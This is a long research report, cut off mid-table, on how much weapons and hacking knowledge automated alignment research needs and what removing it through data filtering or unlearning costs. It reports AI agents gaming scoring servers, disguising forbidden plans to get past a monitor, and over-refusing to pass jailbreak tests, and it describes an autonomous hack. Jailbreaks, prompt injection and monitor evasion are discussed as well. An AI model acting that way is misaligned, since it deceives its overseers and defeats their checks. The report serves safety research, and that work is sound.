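# How much weapons and hacking knowledge AI alignment research needs, and what it would cost to remove

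## The proposal to give alignment research models less dangerous knowledge

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, and to detect when they don't. Until recently people did nearly all of it, but the leading AI companies now want their own models to take on a growing share, from writing and running experiments to, eventually, choosing what to investigate. The models best suited to this work are trained on enormous amounts of general text, which includes virology, the chemistry of poisons and methods for breaking into computers. One proposal is therefore to use a *restricted model*, which either never learned some of this dangerous knowledge or had it removed by its developers. Whether this is a good idea depends on how much of that knowledge alignment research uses, and on what else the model loses when developers remove it.

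### Why laboratories want models to do the research

The argument starts from a shortage of human alignment researchers. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI systems speed up the building of more capable ones. In the other, they speed up the work of making such systems safe. If fast AI labour drives the first loop while the second depends on slower human work, safety work falls behind. Carlsmith's milestone, which he takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike, is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product): AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. A safe superintelligence would qualify, and a much weaker system might too, so building an alignment MVP should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence directly.

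Ajeya Cotra, who works on risk assessment at the evaluation organisation METR, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI systems a larger role as the systems improve. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sketches how such a plan would work. Developers first build agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, and confirm that these agents are not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. The agents then help assemble the safety evidence for the next generation, which does the same for its successor. People hand over primary responsibility once the agents outperform them at every relevant task.

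Early trials are encouraging within narrow limits. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher, a stand-in for supervising AI systems smarter than people. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant that it performed as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the Claude copies reached 0.97 after five further days. But Anthropic chose a problem with a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack, and the best method produced no statistically significant gain when Anthropic tried it on a production model. In a later study, Anthropic had Claude look for fixes to ten alignment failures. Its methods improved results on the target tests for all ten, and on deception they closed 85% of the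 gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers.

### The useful but not yet dangerous period

The proposal can help only if models become good at alignment research before they become able to cause a catastrophe. A commenter discussing Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* wrote that the plan requires, among other things, models that are "not dangerous themselves" and yet capable of alignment research. Carlsmith gives a reason to expect a period when such models exist. An AI able to seize control from people would probably also be able to do expert-level alignment research, partly because it would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for its own successors. So models should be capable of the research by the time they become dangerous, though his argument doesn't establish how much earlier. Cotra calls this period "crunch time", and The Cognitive Revolution's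 *It's Crunch Time* introduces it as "a potentially short window".

If general ability rises steadily, removing dangerous knowledge can lengthen the period in which models are useful for alignment research but not yet able to bring about a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would require knowledge of pathogens and alignment research would not. A model without that knowledge would have to be more capable overall before it became dangerous, but it would become useful for the research as early as before. If the research does need the missing knowledge, or if the removal makes the model worse at everything, the model would also become useful later, and the developer would gain less, perhaps nothing.

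The delay is also temporary. A restricted model could look the information up, or a sufficiently strong one could rediscover it. Current agents work with software tools for days at a time, so looking things up is the more immediate worry. Restricting knowledge also leaves other routes to catastrophe open. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment even if no agent is scheming, because people judge some research tasks badly and miss systematic errors. An agent with no knowledge of virology could make the same errors.

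### Misuse by a person and misuse by the model

Removal addresses two risks. One is that a person uses a model to help with a weapon or a cyberattack. McPhillips (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that Anthropic has blocked several accounts that used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. A model used only inside a laboratory has no public users, so the main threats are insiders and thieves. A thief who takes the model's weights, the numbers that encode everything it has learned, escapes the company's monitoring. The thief could then do what users can already do with models whose weights are published. According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), further training can often undo those models' protections cheaply, and users can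 often remove the systems that screen for dangerous content. Knowledge that was never in the weights is harder to obtain from a stolen model, though someone with enough data and computing power can try to teach it to the model.

The other risk is misuse by a misaligned model, which uses its own knowledge to pursue aims its developers did not intend, even without a malicious user. In July 2026 OpenAI's models autonomously hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Anthropic researchers have argued that sabotage by models deserves attention soon, because a laboratory that relies on automated alignment research will give its first important autonomous projects to the models doing that research. A lack of dangerous knowledge constrains a model whatever its aims, whereas training it to refuse harmful requests is a poor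 defence here because refusal depends on the model's dispositions, which are what the developer is unsure about.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that alignment techniques can increase the risk of misuse, because a model that serves its users more faithfully also does so for users with harmful aims. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model does not create this conflict between reducing misalignment and reducing misuse.

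### Which knowledge, and how it differs from skill

The proposal concerns three bodies of knowledge, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) mapped with specialists in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Biological weapons knowledge covers how to choose, obtain, build, test and release a harmful agent, especially one that spreads between people. Chemical weapons knowledge covers how to acquire source materials, make and purify a toxic compound, and transport and use it covertly. Offensive security knowledge covers how to attack a computer system by gathering information on the target, finding a flaw in its software (vulnerability discovery), turning the flaw into a working attack (exploit development), launching the attack and then keeping control of the machine. Much of this material is dual-use, meaning that it can serve good or bad ends. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind told The Irish Times that the information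 behind a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine.

Knowledge here means facts and protocols, and skill means what a model can work out or carry out with them. Li and colleagues warn that a model may hold plenty of hazardous facts and still lack the reasoning to combine them into the sequence of steps a weapon requires. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) finds that benchmark results do not establish that a model can complete an experiment from start to finish, and that evidence is mixed on how much AI helps people with laboratory tasks. Conversely, a strong enough reasoner can rebuild some knowledge that its training left out. That seems easier for software than for biology, because a model can study a program and test an idea against it in seconds, whereas the properties of a particular virus come from experiments that somebody had to run.

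### Ways to withhold knowledge

Developers train a large model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. In post-training, which is shorter, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant and teach it, among other things, to refuse harmful requests.

Developers can remove or block dangerous knowledge at several points. *Pretraining data filtering* removes documents or words on a chosen subject from the corpus before pretraining, so the model never learns from them. *Unlearning* alters a trained model so that it no longer shows the chosen knowledge. A *removable module* is a part of the network that developers train to hold one subject's knowledge and can later delete. A *safety classifier* is a separate AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones.

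Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that refusal training and safety classifiers leave the knowledge in the model. A determined user may therefore still be able to extract it. In tests described by the Wall Street Journal and summarised in Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, Cisco researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns.

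### Reading the test scores

Almost every study of knowledge removal uses the same two multiple-choice tests. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, was built by Li and colleagues to measure hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Their paper reports 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports 3,668 for the public release. To avoid publishing dangerous information, specialists wrote questions on material that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or is a component of it. They also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that scores on the public set reflect knowledge of the more dangerous material. The other test, MMLU, covers general academic knowledge, from elementary mathematics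 to law, and researchers use it to check what other knowledge a removal has damaged.

Both tests offer four options per question, so a model that guesses at random scores 25%. That is the floor, and a score means little until one subtracts it. If a model knew the answer to some share of the questions and guessed blindly at the rest, the share it knew would be

known share = (score − 25) / 75

with the score in percent. On this rough reading a score of 82%, which Time reported for GPT-4 on the biology questions, corresponds to knowing 76% of the answers. Real models can often rule out one or two options, so the formula is only a guide.

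Correcting for chance matters most for small models. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which filtering lowered a model's score on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so the model went from 8.7 points above chance to 5.8, a loss of a third of its measurable knowledge. The unfiltered model had little of this knowledge, however, and the same percentage reduction would mean far more in a model that began at 80%.

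Li and colleagues reason that a model scoring near 25% on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, while a high scorer may or may not be dangerous. A low score is harder to interpret after unlearning. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Time that such tests show whether a model readily answers questions, but may not show whether the information is really gone. The overall MMLU average can also mislead, because it can hold steady while scores collapse in the few subjects closest to the removed material.

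### Who pays for the removal

Removing dangerous knowledge can harm a model's work in two ways. The model may be slower or fail at tasks that need the knowledge, such as checking whether an agent could break out of its test environment. It may also get worse at tasks that don't need the knowledge. For example, it may write worse code for ordinary experiments because the filter threw out too many programming documents. MMLU partly measures this second kind of harm. It doesn't measure the first kind, which for alignment research can be assessed only by looking at the research tasks themselves.

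Removing biology knowledge from a general product would make it much less useful. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI executives have hesitated to make their models refuse large numbers of biology questions because public-health workers and drug developers depend on the answers. Claude's restrictions reportedly hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. An alignment research model has no such customers, so failing every question about viral proteins matters only to the extent that alignment tasks need the answers. A removal that would ruin a commercial assistant may therefore do almost no harm to an alignment research model.

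Li and colleagues suggest serving an unlearned model to everyday users and keeping the unrestricted one for approved professionals, such as security specialists and virologists. The proposal for alignment research would reverse this usual arrangement by giving the unlearned model to the laboratory's own research agents, because the laboratory is also guarding against the model itself.

Filtering the training data determines what a model learns in pretraining, so a company that wants both a filtered research model and an unfiltered commercial one has to pretrain two models. Anthropic calls this prohibitively expensive at the frontier. Removable modules are meant to produce both versions from one training run.

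### The case for leaving the knowledge out of every frontier model

Some people would go further and keep such material out of the most advanced models, whatever their use. In *On excluding dangerous information from training*, Shay Ben Moshe, who has a background in cybersecurity, proposes excluding records of specific software flaws, attack techniques and hacking tools from training data, along with similarly narrow parts of biology. He argues that a small classifier could find the documents, and that it could miss some without defeating the purpose, because models need many examples to learn from. In his view, most legitimate users would not notice the loss, and those who need the capability, such as professional security testers, could train narrow models. The restriction would hinder both human attackers and misaligned models. Because the burden would be small, careful companies could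 adopt it first, and regulators could use it as a trial of rules on training data. Ben Moshe does not think exclusion solves alignment or does much about superintelligence.

One commenter worried about an AI clever enough to learn hacking from scratch, which excluding hacking knowledge would not prevent. Another objection was that a model ignorant of security would write unsafe code. ShayBenMoshe replied that writing safe code takes quite different knowledge from attacking it. That is plausible for avoiding common programming mistakes, but less so for writing code that must withstand a skilled attacker.

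Researchers have since contributed experimental results. Stephen Casper of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, co-wrote a study of filtered language models. He told the University of Oxford (2025) that removing the knowledge from the start left the model "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts. However, the institute later reported that for protein models, which are smaller and specialised, filtering was effective and selective but its effects did not necessarily survive further training.

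Carlsmith is not convinced that broadly excluding dangerous knowledge is practical for alignment research. Critics of automated alignment, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, argue that the work requires AI systems to engage with dangerous subjects. Yudkowsky's list includes AI design, human psychology, game theory and computer security, but not biology or chemistry. Carlsmith agrees that this requirement counts against automating alignment research, other things being equal. But preventing a model from ever being exposed to those subjects would mean abandoning the usual training on internet text. Because frontier models will have been exposed to them anyway, he thinks the added risk of using such models for alignment research is worth taking.

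## What alignment research tasks draw on

Yudkowsky predicted that alignment research would have to touch the dangerous subjects on his list, and there is now a modest record to compare with that prediction. In three projects by Anthropic and its fellows programme, AI agents devised alignment methods, trained models with them and measured the results. The published details show that the agents used a great deal of machine learning and almost no biology, chemistry or offensive security. However, people chose these tasks partly because they are easy to score, so the record is weaker evidence about the rest of the field.

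A research task can involve dangerous knowledge as subject matter, test material or a working skill. It is subject matter when the research question itself concerns a dangerous topic, such as viruses. It is test material when researchers send a model requests for bomb-making instructions to check that it refuses. It is a working skill when the researcher has to use it, for instance by trying to break out of a test environment to learn whether an agent could. Researchers can often use test material without having the dangerous knowledge themselves, because sending a request doesn't require knowing the answer.

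Most experiments also involve several models. An agent designs the method, a *target model* receives the training, and a *judge model* grades the target's answers. The proposal to restrict alignment research models applies to the agent, so the target and the judge could keep knowledge that the agent lacks.

There appears to be no published survey, taxonomy or count of alignment papers that use weapons or security material. The labels in the two tables below are therefore this report's interpretation of the projects' methods and test lists, not the researchers' own classification.

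### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten alignment failures, one at a time. For each failure, four "librarian" agents first searched the web and wrote a survey of earlier methods. Five researcher agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each researcher read the survey, chose a way of training the target model and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any result. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules. The researcher then trained the target, a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the outcome, and the researcher shared the score with the other four.

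The rules forbade the agents to use test questions as training data, or to have any larger model, including themselves, write the training examples. An improvement therefore had to come from the method. The researchers measured it as the share of the gap to a perfect score that the training closed:

closed share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test has closed half the gap to 1.0. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the fractions closed, so a method that left any one test unimproved scored zero overall.

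On the ten failures, the agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. They also beat the untrained model on another test that the researchers hid from the agents. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The table combines these percentages with the contents of the tests, taken from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, a version of the paper on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog.

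| Alignment failure | What the tests contain | Gap closed | Weapons or hacking material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (caving to a user's mistaken belief) | Questions with a wrong belief attached, requests for feedback, personal disputes | 26% | None |
| Jailbreaks (obeying a disguised harmful request) | Harmful requests with a nonsense suffix, a role-play persona or a rewording | 67% | Test material |
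| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | Text and tool outputs with smuggled instructions | 79% | Test material, in plain language |
| Power seeking | Text adventure games and scenarios that reward grabbing power | 41% | None |
| Deception | Known facts, asked about under pressure to lie | 82% | None |
| Hallucination | Source documents, with answers and summaries to check against them | 40% | None |
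| Social bias | Reference letters, professional biographies, short scenes | 60% | None |
| Privacy violation | Situations in which a model should withhold personal information | 57% | None |
| Reward hacking (exploiting the score instead of doing the task) | Tasks that reveal the scoring rule or allow tampering with it | 96% | None |
| Concealing uncertainty | Questions that call for admitting doubt, including science questions | 39% | Ordinary science only |

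Judging by the test descriptions, eight of the ten failures involve no weapons or hacking material. Some of the work does use ordinary science. To reduce deception, one agent planted false statements about capital cities, currencies and the symbols of chemical elements, and trained the target to correct them. A human researcher's proposal for the same failure used about a thousand science exam questions. A filter aimed at weapons should leave such facts alone, but one that removed all chemistry would remove some of them.

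The agents used the skills of a machine-learning engineer. According to the blog version's breakdown of all 1,601 methods they proposed, 56% mainly used supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers) and 28% mainly used preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers). About 63% added a term to the training objective to keep the target model close to its original behaviour, so that the safety training would not erode its general ability. Program-generated text based on templates was used in 94% of the methods, public datasets in 88%, and the target model's own outputs in 74%. Chen and colleagues did not count how many examples concerned weapons or hacking.

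Removing the agents' internet access had no detectable effect. In a test on sycophancy, agents with neither the internet nor a literature survey closed 20.7% of the gap, agents with a stored survey but no internet closed 29.4%, and agents in the unrestricted set-up closed 23.3%. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs varied by more than the differences between these figures, so the ranking means little. The test still gives some reason to think a laboratory could replace open web access with a prepared library for this sort of work.

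### The human comparison and the limits of the study

The researchers paid 28 people to propose methods under the same rules. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, 2.5 years on average, and had written a paper on one of the failures. They spent up to eight hours on each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass that idea. In a separate comparison, 30 runs that began from a human idea did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

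The comparison favours the agents because the people had one attempt and saw no results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods and so includes some luck. The agents' lead on deception also depends on which human proposals one counts. Human researchers closed 20%, against 85% for the agents, but the 20% is an average of six proposals. According to Anthropic, Claude's best method beat the best of the six by only 20%. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find.

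Their check for lost ability was also loose. The agents' methods had to preserve the target's scores on 300 MMLU questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 instruction-following prompts. With so few questions, a method failed only when a score fell by more than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. The researchers acknowledge that other abilities may have declined unnoticed, and that they did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

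The monitoring model and a later review found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 research records. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, it copied the format of a test into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer.

Anthropic also tried the approach on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours fixing an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet built about 2,400 training examples from simple templates and public datasets, and the fixed model scored 65% on an automated audit, against 72% for the released model. The larger model did not require more specialised material. But the audit covered only ten failures, and an agent has no test to work against for a failure that nobody has noticed yet. The paper's title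 reflects this limit by using "well-characterized" where the blog version has "reliably".

### What the jailbreak and prompt-injection tests contain

A *jailbreak* is a way of phrasing a harmful request so that a model answers it when it would normally refuse. The agents developed their jailbreak defences against two collections of such requests, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. The researchers held back a third, StrongREJECT, for the final check.

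*HarmBench* (2024) has seven categories, including one for cybercrime and unauthorised intrusion and one for chemical and biological weapons and illegal drugs. In a random sample of 50 of the 400 requests in *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026), eight were chemical or biological and seven concerned cybercrime, or 30% in total. With a sample that small, the estimate could be off by about 12 percentage points. The two categories also include milder material, such as drugs and ways to defeat CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots.

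The other collections contain less of this material. *JailbreakBench* (2024) has 100 requests in ten categories, one of which is malware and hacking. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that each category has ten requests, so hacking makes up 10%. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) puts hacking and malware under non-violent crimes, weapon manufacture under illegal goods, and the intentional spread of disease under violence, with no separate category for any of them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a newer collection that the agents did not use, has 264 requests, of which 24 (9%) are about indiscriminate weapons.

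The agents never saw the test requests. Their briefings named the tests and gave the target's current scores but no examples, and the operating system blocked their access to the hidden test. For training, they could take harmful requests from public datasets such as BeaverTails. Most of their jailbreak methods combined safety fine-tuning with an adjustment to the *refusal direction*, a pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanies refusing. Finding that direction requires a set of requests the model refuses and a set it accepts. None of this requires an agent to know how to carry out a harmful request.

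Some knowledge would help in telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A model can score well on jailbreak tests by refusing nearly everything. In a side experiment, Chen and colleagues had a team of agents optimise against HarmBench alone, and the agents found this shortcut. Their methods that passed a check for excessive refusal closed 28.6% of the gap, while those that failed it closed 80.1%. Researchers prevent this by training the target model on harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. JailbreakBench includes 100 such requests. They are easy to write for burglary but harder for virology, where an agent without specialist knowledge may not know which laboratory questions are routine.

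Grading also requires subject knowledge. In the study's audits, a clear refusal scored 1 and concrete, usable help with the harmful request scored 8 to 10, with partial help in between. Recognising a refusal takes no expertise, but telling a working synthesis from plausible nonsense requires knowledge of chemistry. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading, separately from the agents, so a laboratory could give a restricted agent's results to a knowledgeable judge that has no tools and returns only a score.

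A laboratory might try to avoid using weapons material by training refusals on fraud and theft and hoping the model also refuses requests about pathogens. The evidence on this approach is discouraging, though indirect. Three teams each optimised against a single jailbreak collection. Each improved on its own collection, but the average change on the tests it had not seen was close to zero. The collections differ in attack style and grading as well as subject, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of subject. The results still suggest that a defence should train on the requests it is meant to stop. People or an unrestricted model would have to supply the requests about weapons.

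In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides an instruction in material that a model processes, such as a web page or the output of a tool. The agents worked on tests in which the hidden text tried to take control of the model or extract its confidential instructions, and the held-out test placed the model among software tools. These attacks are written in ordinary language and do not depend on a software flaw, so the agents did not need to find vulnerabilities or develop exploits. They did need to think like an attacker. Much of the writing on prompt injection appears alongside other security material, so a broad filter on hacking could remove it by accident.

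### Weak-to-strong supervision and the A3 agent

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, spring 2026) covers the training of a strong model with a weak teacher, and its subject matter was even further from weapons. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. The other two were to judge whether a mathematics solution or a program was correct. Even if a few of the chat comparisons concerned a harmful request, the student only had to predict the preferred answer.

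The agents' methods relied on statistics and on the student's internal activity. One method searched the student's activations for a direction that separates true from false statements, then gave more weight to training examples where that direction agreed with the teacher. It recovered 93% of the gap between the teacher and a fully supervised student. Another modelled how likely the teacher was to be wrong on each example and used that to correct its labels, recovering 78%. The best method also worked on new subjects, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The 800 hours of agent work cost about $18,000.

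Security came into the project through the design of its scoring system. The agents could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, and they discovered that they could learn the correct answer to a question by changing that one prediction and seeing whether the score rose. On the code task, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. The tricks required no knowledge of hacking, so a restricted agent could probably find them too. Designing a scoring system that withstands them is closer to security work, and people did it, so a tally of what the agents did will undercount the security expertise that the research as a whole required.

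*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that repairs a model after someone finds a single example of bad behaviour. The agent forms a hypothesis about what kind of query provokes the behaviour, writes 20 harmful and 20 harmless queries to match, and measures how often the model fails on them. It uses the results to form the next hypotheses. Ten rounds of five or six hypotheses yield roughly 1,000 to 1,200 harmful queries. The agent then fine-tunes the model on a mixture of the harmful queries, the harmless queries and general training data, adjusting the proportions over repeated attempts.

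The researchers tested A3 on sycophancy, political neutrality and "nesting" jailbreaks, which combine several simple tricks in one request. On an outside test of sycophancy, the target model's failure rate fell from 68% to 42%. Its share of neutral answers to political questions rose from 46% to 70%, with almost no change in general knowledge. Results were worse for a second target model: sycophancy fell only slightly, and the agent had to use 85% of its training budget on general data to keep the model from losing knowledge.

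Work on sycophancy and political neutrality uses none of the three dangerous subjects. For jailbreaks, A3 writes the harmful queries itself, unlike the August agents. A restricted agent could still write a crude request for a nerve agent, since that only requires naming the weapon. It would struggle to write a request like a trained chemist's, which would ask about one difficult step without mentioning a weapon, so it would need queries of that kind written by someone else.

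### An inventory by kind of task

The second table extends the reading to the main kinds of alignment research, including those that agents have barely attempted.

| Kind of task | What the automated researchers did | Biology and chemistry | Offensive security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Fine-tuned models against ten failures | Test material for jailbreaks only | Test material for jailbreaks and prompt injection only |
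| Oversight of stronger models by weaker ones | Trained a student from a weak teacher's labels | Not used | Not used, though one task needed ordinary programming |
| Interpretability (studying a model's internal activity) | Probed and adjusted activations as part of a training method | Not used | Not used |
| Evaluation of behaviour | Built or optimised against tests and simulated conversations | Test material in a small share | Test material, and subject matter where the question is sabotage |
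| Safeguards | Trained models to resist jailbreaks and prompt injection | Test material, and some knowledge to judge answers | Test material, and some working skill |
| Infrastructure | Little, because people built the isolation and scoring systems | Not used | Working skill |

Interpretability rarely needs dangerous knowledge because its methods work on any subject. In the August study, 24% of the methods adjusted the target's activations, mostly to strengthen or weaken traits such as sycophancy. Work on knowledge removal is an exception, because checking that a model has forgotten how to culture a pathogen requires knowing what it should have forgotten. A restricted agent would be poorly suited to that check.

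The label for evaluation depends on where alignment research ends. Measuring whether a model can help build a weapon is a safety task that draws heavily on biology and chemistry, as making WMDP did, but it tests the model's ability, whereas alignment research is about its goals. Many laboratories have the same teams do both, and those teams would find a restricted agent much less useful than the table suggests. The ten-failure study contains a mild version of this overlap. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues had agents improve ten traits at once on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. One trait was "harmful uplift", a model's willingness to give useful help with harm. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best acceptable method closed only 9.4% of the gap on that trait, less than on any of the other nine.

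The need for security knowledge is likely to grow as agents take over more of the work. The programme that Bowkis and colleagues sketch ends with an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. No benchmark provides this estimate, and anyone making it has to consider how a scheming agent might tamper with logs or evade a monitor, which takes practical skill in offensive security. Most of the need for security knowledge lies in protecting the training systems and testing safeguards, which later sections cover. Biology and chemistry have no comparable role in the assessment.

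### Estimating the cost of the missing knowledge

A simple formula turns the inventory into a cost. Suppose a share *w* of the work needs the removed knowledge and takes *s* times as long without it. Suppose also that the removal slows all other work by a fraction *k*. Compared with an unrestricted model, the work then takes

relative time = (1 − w)(1 + k) + ws

A result of 1 means no loss. The extra time is the direct loss, w(s − 1), on tasks that need the removed knowledge, plus the collateral loss, k(1 − w), on everything else.

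If w = 2%, s = 5 and k = 0, the relative time is 0.98 + 0.10 = 1.08, so the research takes 8% longer, entirely because of the lost knowledge. If w = 0.5%, s = 5 and k = 3%, the relative time is 0.995 × 1.03 + 0.025, or about 1.05. The lost knowledge adds 2% and the damage to unrelated work adds about 3%. With these values of w and s, the damage to unrelated work causes more of the delay whenever k exceeds about 2%.

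These numbers are illustrations, and no one has measured w. The ten-failure study gives a rough guide for its own kind of work. Jailbreaks were one of the ten failures, and between 10% and 30% of the requests in the two collections that the agents optimised against concerned hacking or chemical and biological subjects. If every failure took equal effort, 1% to 3% of the work would involve such requests. The share that needs the knowledge should be smaller, since the agents never had to answer a request. For a team that builds secure test environments, w for offensive security might be 30%, and with s = 5 and k = 0 the relative time would be 2.2. The calculation is best done separately for each kind of task and each body of knowledge, because a single figure for all alignment research would hide this difference.

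The value of k is hard to measure. The August study's check for lost ability allowed drops of around ten points on a standard test, and a check that loose would also miss a removal that made an agent slightly worse at programming. The direct way to find both s and k would be to run a restricted agent and an unrestricted one on the same tasks, but none of the three projects did this.

Extra agent hours cost little. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid human researchers. If a restricted agent takes five hours on a task instead of one, the task costs about $20 instead of $4. A laboratory that can run more agents in parallel may avoid any delay.

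The formula fails when the restricted model cannot do a task at all, because no finite value of s describes that case. A laboratory then has to give the task to a person or an unrestricted model, which adds the work of handing it over and any risk from using the unrestricted model. If nobody does the task and the rest of the work depends on it, the whole project could be lost, however small w is. The formula also adds up hours as if tasks were independent, but a secure test environment has to exist before any experiment can run in it, so a delay in building it holds up everything that follows.

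The formula also counts only time, so it misses mistakes that a restricted agent makes while working at normal speed. For example, an agent that knows no virology could write a set of "harmless" laboratory questions, unknowingly include several dangerous ones, and train a model to answer them.

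## Filtering biology and chemistry out of the training data

If alignment research uses as little biology and chemistry as the record so far suggests, the effect of removing them on that research depends mainly on k, the slowdown in all the other work. Three teams have measured something close to k by pretraining language models on a corpus with and without the unwanted text and comparing them on ordinary tests. The filtered models lost little performance outside biology and medicine, but all the models were weak by current standards, and nobody tested them on research tasks.

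### How to build a filter

A filter needs a definition of what it should catch. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) took its definition from WMDP, whose makers had collected 24,453 scientific papers on hazardous or closely related biology and another 66,360 on general biology. Anthropic used a written policy on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, with a list of topics that included diagnosis, physiology and virology but excluded public health, psychiatry and pregnancy. Any such definition is somewhat arbitrary, and the filter applies it to hundreds of millions of documents.

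O'Brien and colleagues next built a word list by having a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 of the hazardous papers and confirm that each term was related to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in hazardous papers, which left 6,178 terms. The list includes families of viruses, ordinary laboratory supplies and the word "bioinformatics". Searching for words takes little compute, so they could run the list over all 410 million documents in the main corpus and send on any document that contained two or more terms. On a set of labelled documents, the list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

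A classifier then checked the flagged documents. The team built it by training ModernBERT, a small language model, on about 198,000 labelled documents to estimate the probability that a text is hazardous. Nearly all the hazardous examples were scientific papers, but most of the corpus was web pages, so the team used one language model to rewrite the papers as lectures, exams and articles, and another to label about 75,000 web documents.

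In Anthropic's 2025 filtering experiment, Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier by their F1 scores. F1 combines the share of flagged text that is harmful with the share of harmful text that is flagged, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, scored 0.96 but cost too much to run over a whole corpus. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. But when the researchers filtered a corpus with the small model first and Claude as a second check, the model they pretrained on it did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that their test documents, which Claude had written, differed too much from real training data. A good classifier score is therefore weak evidence that a filter works, and the reliable check is to train a model on the filtered corpus.

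Developers also have to choose a threshold, the probability above which the filter removes a document. A low threshold misses less hazardous text but discards more harmless text. At a threshold of 0.5, O'Brien and colleagues' word list and classifier together removed 0.94% of the main corpus, or about 3.9 million documents. The word list alone removed 8.42%, or about 34.5 million. For the classifier in their main experiments, O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold near 0.01 and accepted many false alarms.

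Most of the computation goes into training a new model on the filtered data. Each 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Deep Ignorance* took about five days to train on 128 GPUs, and filtering added less than 1% to the computation. Filtering therefore adds little for a laboratory that is about to pretrain a model anyway, but a laboratory that has already trained its model would have to train another. Filtering only the later part of the corpus is a poor substitute, because Rathi and Radford found that starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

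### What the filtered models no longer knew

In *Deep Ignorance*, the study of filtered models that Stephen Casper co-wrote, the researchers trained each model on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first 500 billion came from web pages. The final 50 billion, a stage the researchers call annealing, contained extra scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and question-and-answer data.

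They compared two filters with an unfiltered model. The strong filter used only the word list in both stages, and removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final stage. The weak filter worked the same way in the main stage but added the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96%. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
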